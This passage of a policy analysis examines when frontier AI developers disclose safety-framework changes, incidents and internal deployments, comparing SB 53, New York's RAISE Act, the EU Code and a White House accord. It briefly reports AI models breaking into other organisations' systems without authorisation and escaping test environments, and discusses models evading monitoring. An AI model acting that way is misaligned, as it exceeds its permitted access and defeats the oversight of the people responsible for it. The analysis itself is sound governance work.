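| Google DeepMind took a number out of a danger threshold | 22 September 2025 | The new text was public at once; Stelling and colleagues pointed out the change that December | DeepMind itemised its next revision |
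| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own | 24 February 2026 | The same day, from Anthropic | Criticism from the Future of Life Institute in July and a public campaign in November |
| Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft AI safety bill | By September 2026 | Mid-October 2026, after the press obtained a copy | Its head of federal affairs explained the draft within days |
| Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models | Not public | 30 November 2026, from its chief executive | Too recent to tell |

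The middle columns understate the delays, because a company usually decides to change a rule some time before it publishes the new text, and outsiders rarely learn when. Someone may have noticed the Meta or OpenAI changes before Zhu did. The Midas Project, a non-profit, keeps a log of unannounced edits to AI companies' policies. The table also can't include anything a company has kept secret.

With those reservations, the cases suggest that openness does not always benefit a company. Companies had little visible trouble after the three changes they made without a proper explanation. Anthropic explained its February revision at length the same day, yet the revision became one of the main charges against it nine months later.

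The draft bill went as the experiments on exposure would predict. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft put ideas the company had advocated publicly for months into legislative language. That may well be true, but he gave this explanation after critics had read the draft. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino had offered to fix details and missed what was wrong with circulating such a bill at all.

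### Was Anthropic punished for publishing so much?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, that it uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and that it is "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

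The statement targets Anthropic, even though Anthropic had the highest score in both Stelling and colleagues' study and the Future of Life Institute's index, and is the only developer that publishes redlines. The signers include Max Tegmark, the institute's chair; David Krueger, who sat on the panel that had given Anthropic the top grade four months earlier; and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, which got an F.

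The two judgements don't really conflict, because Anthropic's top grade was a C+. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written three weeks before the statement, had argued that a company can be the best available and still not good enough.

A cynical executive might conclude that Anthropic should have published less, since a firm that never promises to pause can't break that promise. Anthropic's critics knew about its pause commitments because it had published them, and knew it had dropped them because it announced the change. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, but nobody organised a thousand signatures against them. Grubb makes a similar point, that publishing good news now makes a later silence harder to explain.

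The comparison with Meta and OpenAI undermines the argument, though. Meta plainly disclosed that it had replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". OpenAI disclosed in its changelog that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Neither company faced a campaign like this one, so publicly announcing a retreat was not enough to cause it.

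The organisers gave a different reason for singling Anthropic out. They wrote that it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and trades on that reputation, and they timed the statement to its share sale. In Lee's experiment on company crises, confession stopped helping when people noticed an attempt to persuade them, and the signatories plainly had noticed one. As far as anyone can tell from one case, Anthropic suffered for the gap between its reputation and its conduct, which was easy to measure because the company had published so much.

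The signatories also claimed that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". This is wrong about the pledge that mattered most to them, the commitment to pause, which Anthropic removed in February 2026. Zhu, who had no reason to favor Anthropic, classes the removal as announced and explained. Anthropic wrote that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and it retained a promise to delay development if it had a clear lead over its competitors.

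"Quietly" is a fairer description of the rest of that revision. Anthropic's account left out 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The word is fairer still for the October 2024 revision. Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause if its models outran its safety measures with one to act "promptly to reduce interim risk" while it caught up, and Zhu found no mention of this in the changelog. If Anthropic had published a redline for either revision, critics would have had more to quote, but they could hardly have said it made the changes quietly.

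It is also unclear how heavy the punishment was. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, making it the largest such sale ever. Nobody knows what it would have raised without the statement. Investors were judging future profits, and people can buy shares in a company they don't trust. The signatories included many academics and campaigners who already followed AI closely, so the statement is no better a measure of general opinion than the 2019 petition against Google's council.

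Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He may have been planning this for months. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to take much the same kind of step. The version list on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), last updated two days after the announcement, still showed the July framework as current. Anthropic told the public about the pause straight away, but without publishing any change to the rules that are meant to govern when it pauses.

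## Rules that set the date of disclosure

Anthropic's chief executive chose the day the public learned of the company's pause. Google, Cruise and Harvard also chose when to disclose, unless somebody else did so first. Lawmakers have begun to take that choice away from AI developers. California has set deadlines for the largest developers since January 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027. The European Union has its own timetable, and six companies have accepted dates from the White House. Much of the information these rules require goes to officials and is not made public.

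### Discretion, calendar dates and triggers

A company with full discretion over when it discloses will be tempted to wait whenever it expects a calmer audience later and a low risk of exposure, which is the trade-off behind the earlier break-even calculation. Outsiders can't tell whether an announcement is late because the work was slow or because the company chose to wait. But discretion also lets a company disclose sooner than any law would require, as Anthropic did when it explained its February 2026 revision the same day.

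A fixed calendar date prevents a company from choosing when to disclose, because the company accepts the date before it knows whether the day will fall in the middle of an argument. Anyone can see if it misses the date. The drawback is delay. If something happens at a random time, the public waits on average half the interval between reports to learn of it, which is about six weeks with quarterly reports and six months with annual ones. A company can also time a change to make the delay longer, for example by weakening a rule the day after publishing its annual report and keeping the change quiet for almost a year.

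A trigger rule requires disclosure within a set time after an event, such as a release, a revision or an accident. The delay can then be short, and it is the same for good news and bad. But developers may dispute whether the event happened. They may claim that an edit was not "material" or an accident not "critical", and they can avoid a rule about releases by using their best model only in-house. Outsiders also can't check a thirty-day deadline if they don't know when the event occurred. Meta, for example, changed two commitments in March 2025 without changing the document's version number.

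### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses all of these methods. It became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect the following January. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

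Each company covered by the law must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, cybersecurity and "internal governance practices". But the law does not require a company to name the members of its safety committee or say whether the committee can overrule the chief executive. A company could comply and still leave readers unable to work out who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute had this problem with Google DeepMind.

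Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has thirty days to publish the new text and a justification. The law doesn't define "material", and the justification need not list the changes, so a company can explain its reasons in general terms and leave out many of the edits. Zhu's silent revision data suggest that companies still do this. In the four revisions that American companies made after SB 53 took effect, they failed to fully announce 143 of 215 material changes (67%), compared with 92 of 153 (60%) in the three earlier revisions. Seven revisions by different companies can't show that the law made no difference, but they show no sign of improvement.

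Releases have the tightest deadline. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than when it makes the model available to others, and a system card counts. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The public gets this information by release day, but has no right to it earlier, when it could still affect the decision to release.

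A developer may redact these documents only to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and to keep the full version for five years.

Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use in-house, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify, which gives them some discretion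 over the timing.

California exempts these reports from its public records law because the legislature was concerned that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption has no end date, but the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

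Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A company also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. This makes once-voluntary promises enforceable, but it gives companies a reason to promise less.

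SB 53 also bars developers from punishing staff who work on safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a breach of the law. As a result, a company that waits to disclose is more likely to be exposed.

### How SB 53 has worked so far

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a review of SB 53 written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, a year after the law passed. It describes a dilemma in which officials who regulate AI too early may lock in bad policies, while officials who wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives officials some ways to check.

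The review concludes that SB 53 is a first step. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The review is a guide to putting such laws into practice, so it does not settle whether SB 53 has made anyone trust developers more. The legislature assumed that it would, writing in the act that public trust would "significantly benefit" from access to information. The vaccine experiments support that assumption up to a point, but openness about drawbacks also made people less willing to be vaccinated.

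The reviewers know the law well but are not disinterested. The "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), and Singer and Cuéllar worked on both that report and the review. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, another of the review's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

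The weakness in incident reporting was already public when Carnegie published. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that a hack by an OpenAI system fell outside SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured, and most other harm counts only at a catastrophic scale. The remaining category is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model can break into another organisation's computers without meeting any of these tests.

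The public heard about such break-ins anyway. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies therefore disclosed more than the law required. This may have been an easy choice, because a company whose model has broken into somebody else's system can expect the victim to find out.

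When a developer publicly commits to releasing a document at a specific event, such as a model release, outsiders can at least easily tell if it is missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of the risk of losing control of a model, and had not published them for its latest releases. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

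In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November, California released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

### New York, the European Union and the White House

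New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley). She had complained that the original bill was too vague, and the amendments bring it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

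New York will require large developers to publish a framework and reports on their models, and to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines. An office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the act alongside the state attorney general. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this office can accept federal rules in place of the state's incident reporting. Illinois has also passed a law on frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the New York and California laws.

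The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Under its safety chapter, most documents go to the European Commission's AI Office. A company that signs must give the office its full framework within five business days of adopting or updating it, with a log of what changed and why. It must also submit a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the European market. Its first report of a serious incident is due within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

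The public sees much less under the Code, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks. The changelog rule is stronger than California's requirement for a justification, but the changelog goes to the AI Office, not the public.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest of the four on disclosure. President Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Mascellino reported that it creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

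The original accord set no dates. The companies accepted some on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

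These dates usefully force the companies to create governance bodies, but the commitments require a company to publish only its plan for technical controls. The auditors' findings go to the board committee, so a company could meet every deadline without making them public.

| What happens | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE (from January 2027) | EU Code (signatories) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
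| A framework changes | Public: new text and justification within 30 days | Public, in line with California | Officials: full text and changelog within 5 business days | No disclosure duty |
| A company releases a model | Public: report by release day | Public: report on the model | Officials: report by release day | No disclosure duty |
| An incident occurs | Officials: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Officials: 72 hours | Officials: 2 to 15 days | No disclosure duty |
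| A company uses a model in-house | Officials: summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Officials: periodic reports | Officials: covered in the model report | Internal controls only |

Small differences in wording can decide whether a disclosure deadline starts to run. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that governments broadly agree on the outlines of the rules but disagree about key definitions and scope.

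### Good reasons to hold something back

Some material should stay secret, at least for a while, and each reason covers less than companies tend to claim.

Security is the most obvious reason to delay disclosure. If a company explains exactly how it monitors its models, a hacker or a model with harmful goals could learn to avoid the monitoring. That justifies withholding the mechanism until the company replaces it, but it doesn't justify withholding who reviews the monitoring or what they can do if it fails. Dangerous technical detail, such as research on biological weapons, may have to stay secret permanently, but the company can still publish that it ran a test, roughly how the model performed, and what it decided as a result.

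Privacy protects employees who report problems and people whose data appears in an investigation. Their need for it doesn't expire, but removing their names usually meets it. People who accept a seat on an oversight board have a weaker claim to anonymity, although the treatment of ATEAC's members shows why some would want it.

Committee members may also argue less frankly if they expect their drafts to become public. This is a reason to delay disclosure only until the decision takes effect. The company can then publish the decision and its grounds without publishing the minutes. If it waits until then, outsiders learn of the decision too late to influence it, unless the company publishes a draft for comment.

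Legal exposure is different because secrecy here protects the company, often at the public's expense. Companies do have reason to worry about it. OpenAI had disclosed a testing incident by September 2026, and in November California's attorney general sued the company over cybersecurity incidents. California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. After these events, a lawyer might well advise another company to admit nothing. But litigation can last for years, so a company that waits for it to finish may never speak, and Cruise's fines show that silence can also bring legal penalties.

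Lawmakers can reduce this conflict without allowing more secrecy. American law bars litigants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, which makes it easier for the board to publish frank findings about air crashes. None of the rules for AI developers in the table gives protection this broad, although SB 53 doesn't punish a wrong statement if the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

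When an incident under investigation is also in the headlines, the reason for secrecy ends with the investigation, whatever the public mood.

### Software security and secrecy with a deadline

For decades, software companies have dealt with the problem of when to disclose security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used program can't announce it right away, because criminals would use it before the company could fix it. But if the researcher tells only the company, it may leave the flaw unfixed for years because its customers don't know about it.

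The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher reports a software flaw privately to the company, which gets a fixed period to repair it. They then publish, ideally together, so that customers can install the repair and other engineers can learn from the mistake. If the company misses the deadline, the researcher can publish anyway. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

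Project Zero's 90-day deadline has also caused disputes. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to fix it, and Microsoft complained that Google had put customers at risk to make a point. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies with a fix nearly ready, but it kept the deadline, which most companies meet. Project Zero reported that companies fixed about 93% of the flaws it sent them under the deadline between 2019 and 2021.

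In 2025 Project Zero began a trial that bears more directly on AI governance. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the names of the company and product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day disclosure deadline expires. It withholds technical details that would help an attacker.

After an incident or a failed test, a developer could likewise disclose at once that something happened, name the officials it has told, and set a date for a fuller account. California's system lacks that last step. An incident report can remain unpublished at the Office of Emergency Services indefinitely, and the yearly summary won't identify the company.

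The comparison with software breaks down over who controls the date of disclosure. An outsider usually finds a software flaw and can publish it if the company stalls. An AI developer usually discovers its own problem, so nobody can threaten to publish it unless an auditor, regulator or employee also knows. This makes outside access valuable even if outsiders must keep quiet at first. Most facts about safety governance also don't need a delay. Revealing that a safety committee is only advisory doesn't help a hacker, so the company doesn't need 90 days before disclosing it.

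### Models used only inside the company

Disclosure rules tied to releases miss models that a developer never releases. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party for something other than testing. A company could use its strongest model for a year to write code and train successors without having to publish a report on it. A pause in releases, like Anthropic's, may also delay public reports even though internal work continues.

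Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should reveal about such use. They propose disclosures in four categories, covering models that carry out sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining a developer's core systems:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose |
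|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability; the share of in-house computing that these models use |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human direction; how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models; whether anyone has tried to fool the monitoring |
| Governance | Which uses the company bans; roughly how many staff have access; how it reviews its practices |

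Under one proposed schedule, developers would report test scores with every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The 90-day limit stops a company from avoiding the duty by calling each update minor, and the requirement to report with major updates stops it from delaying a report on a big update until the next date.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal work could reveal a company's strategy and push rivals to speed up. They suggest that companies give auditors and regulators the sensitive details first, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. The public would get some information, such as how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, after a short delay, and would get only a summary of other information.

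Experts with access can find problems that publication alone would not reveal. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody outside the company would have found them without access, and publishing them immediately would have been reckless.

The proposal can't remove every incentive to stay silent. Charnock and colleagues concede that although a summary may limit public embarrassment, regulators could still dislike what they read. They reply that finding a worrying practice early is in the developer's own interest. That is true of a company that wants to fix the practice, but less persuasive for one that profits from it.

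Telling officials first also carries a risk that this literature tends to omit. People who learn that others heard first may take the delay as an insult, as Alameda's council did, or as proof of a private arrangement. A company can reduce this risk without revealing sensitive material by announcing when it has briefed a regulator and when the public will get its own version.

### A threshold weakened during a row

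The rules are easiest to compare using a hypothetical case. A large American developer has signed the EU Code and the White House accord, and both state laws cover it. Its framework requires extra security for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. Its newest model completes 60% and is already in use inside the company.

On Monday 1 March 2027, while newspapers are reporting heavily on a rival's accident, the company raises the threshold from 50% to 75%, so the model no longer needs the extra security. The company plans to release it on 1 June.

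| Date | Rule | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March (day 7) | EU Code | The AI Office | The full new framework, with a log of the change and the reason |
| 31 March (day 30) | SB 53, and RAISE on the same pattern | Everyone | The new framework and a justification |
| By about the end of May | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of the risks of in-house use |
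| 1 June (day 92) | SB 53 and RAISE | Everyone | A report on the released model, assessed against the 75% threshold |
| 1 January 2028 (day 306) | An imaginary rule with one fixed date a year | Everyone | The framework as it then stands |
| No date | White House accord | The company's board committee, perhaps | Whatever its auditor and internal team report |
| No date | The company's discretion | Whoever it chooses, or everyone after a leak | Whatever it decides to tell them |

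European officials would know within a week, but might not tell anyone. Californians would wait up to a month. That is long enough for news coverage of the rival's accident to die down, but distrust of genetically modified food in Britain took about three years to fade. A thirty-day limit therefore lets a company avoid making its announcement in the worst week, but not wait out lasting distrust.

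The more serious problem is that people could miss the change on 31 March. A justification that mentions "updating our cybersecurity thresholds to reflect better tests" may satisfy the law, but a reader would have to compare two documents to find that the threshold had risen from 50% to 75%. By June the report on the new model could truthfully state that the model fell below the threshold. Anyone who read only that report would not know that the model had been above the threshold in February.

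If the company released the model on 10 March instead, the report would be due that day, but the company could wait until 31 March to publish the new framework. If it did, the report would rely on a different threshold from the one in the published framework for three weeks, and the company might be held responsible for a misleading statement, which SB 53 also prohibits.

A legislature could close most of these gaps by requiring a company to publish any weaker threshold, with the old and new wording side by side, before it takes effect. The company could still change its rules during a controversy and redact details that would help a hacker. But it would have to keep the extra security on the model until it published the change, so waiting for press coverage to die down would prolong that burden.
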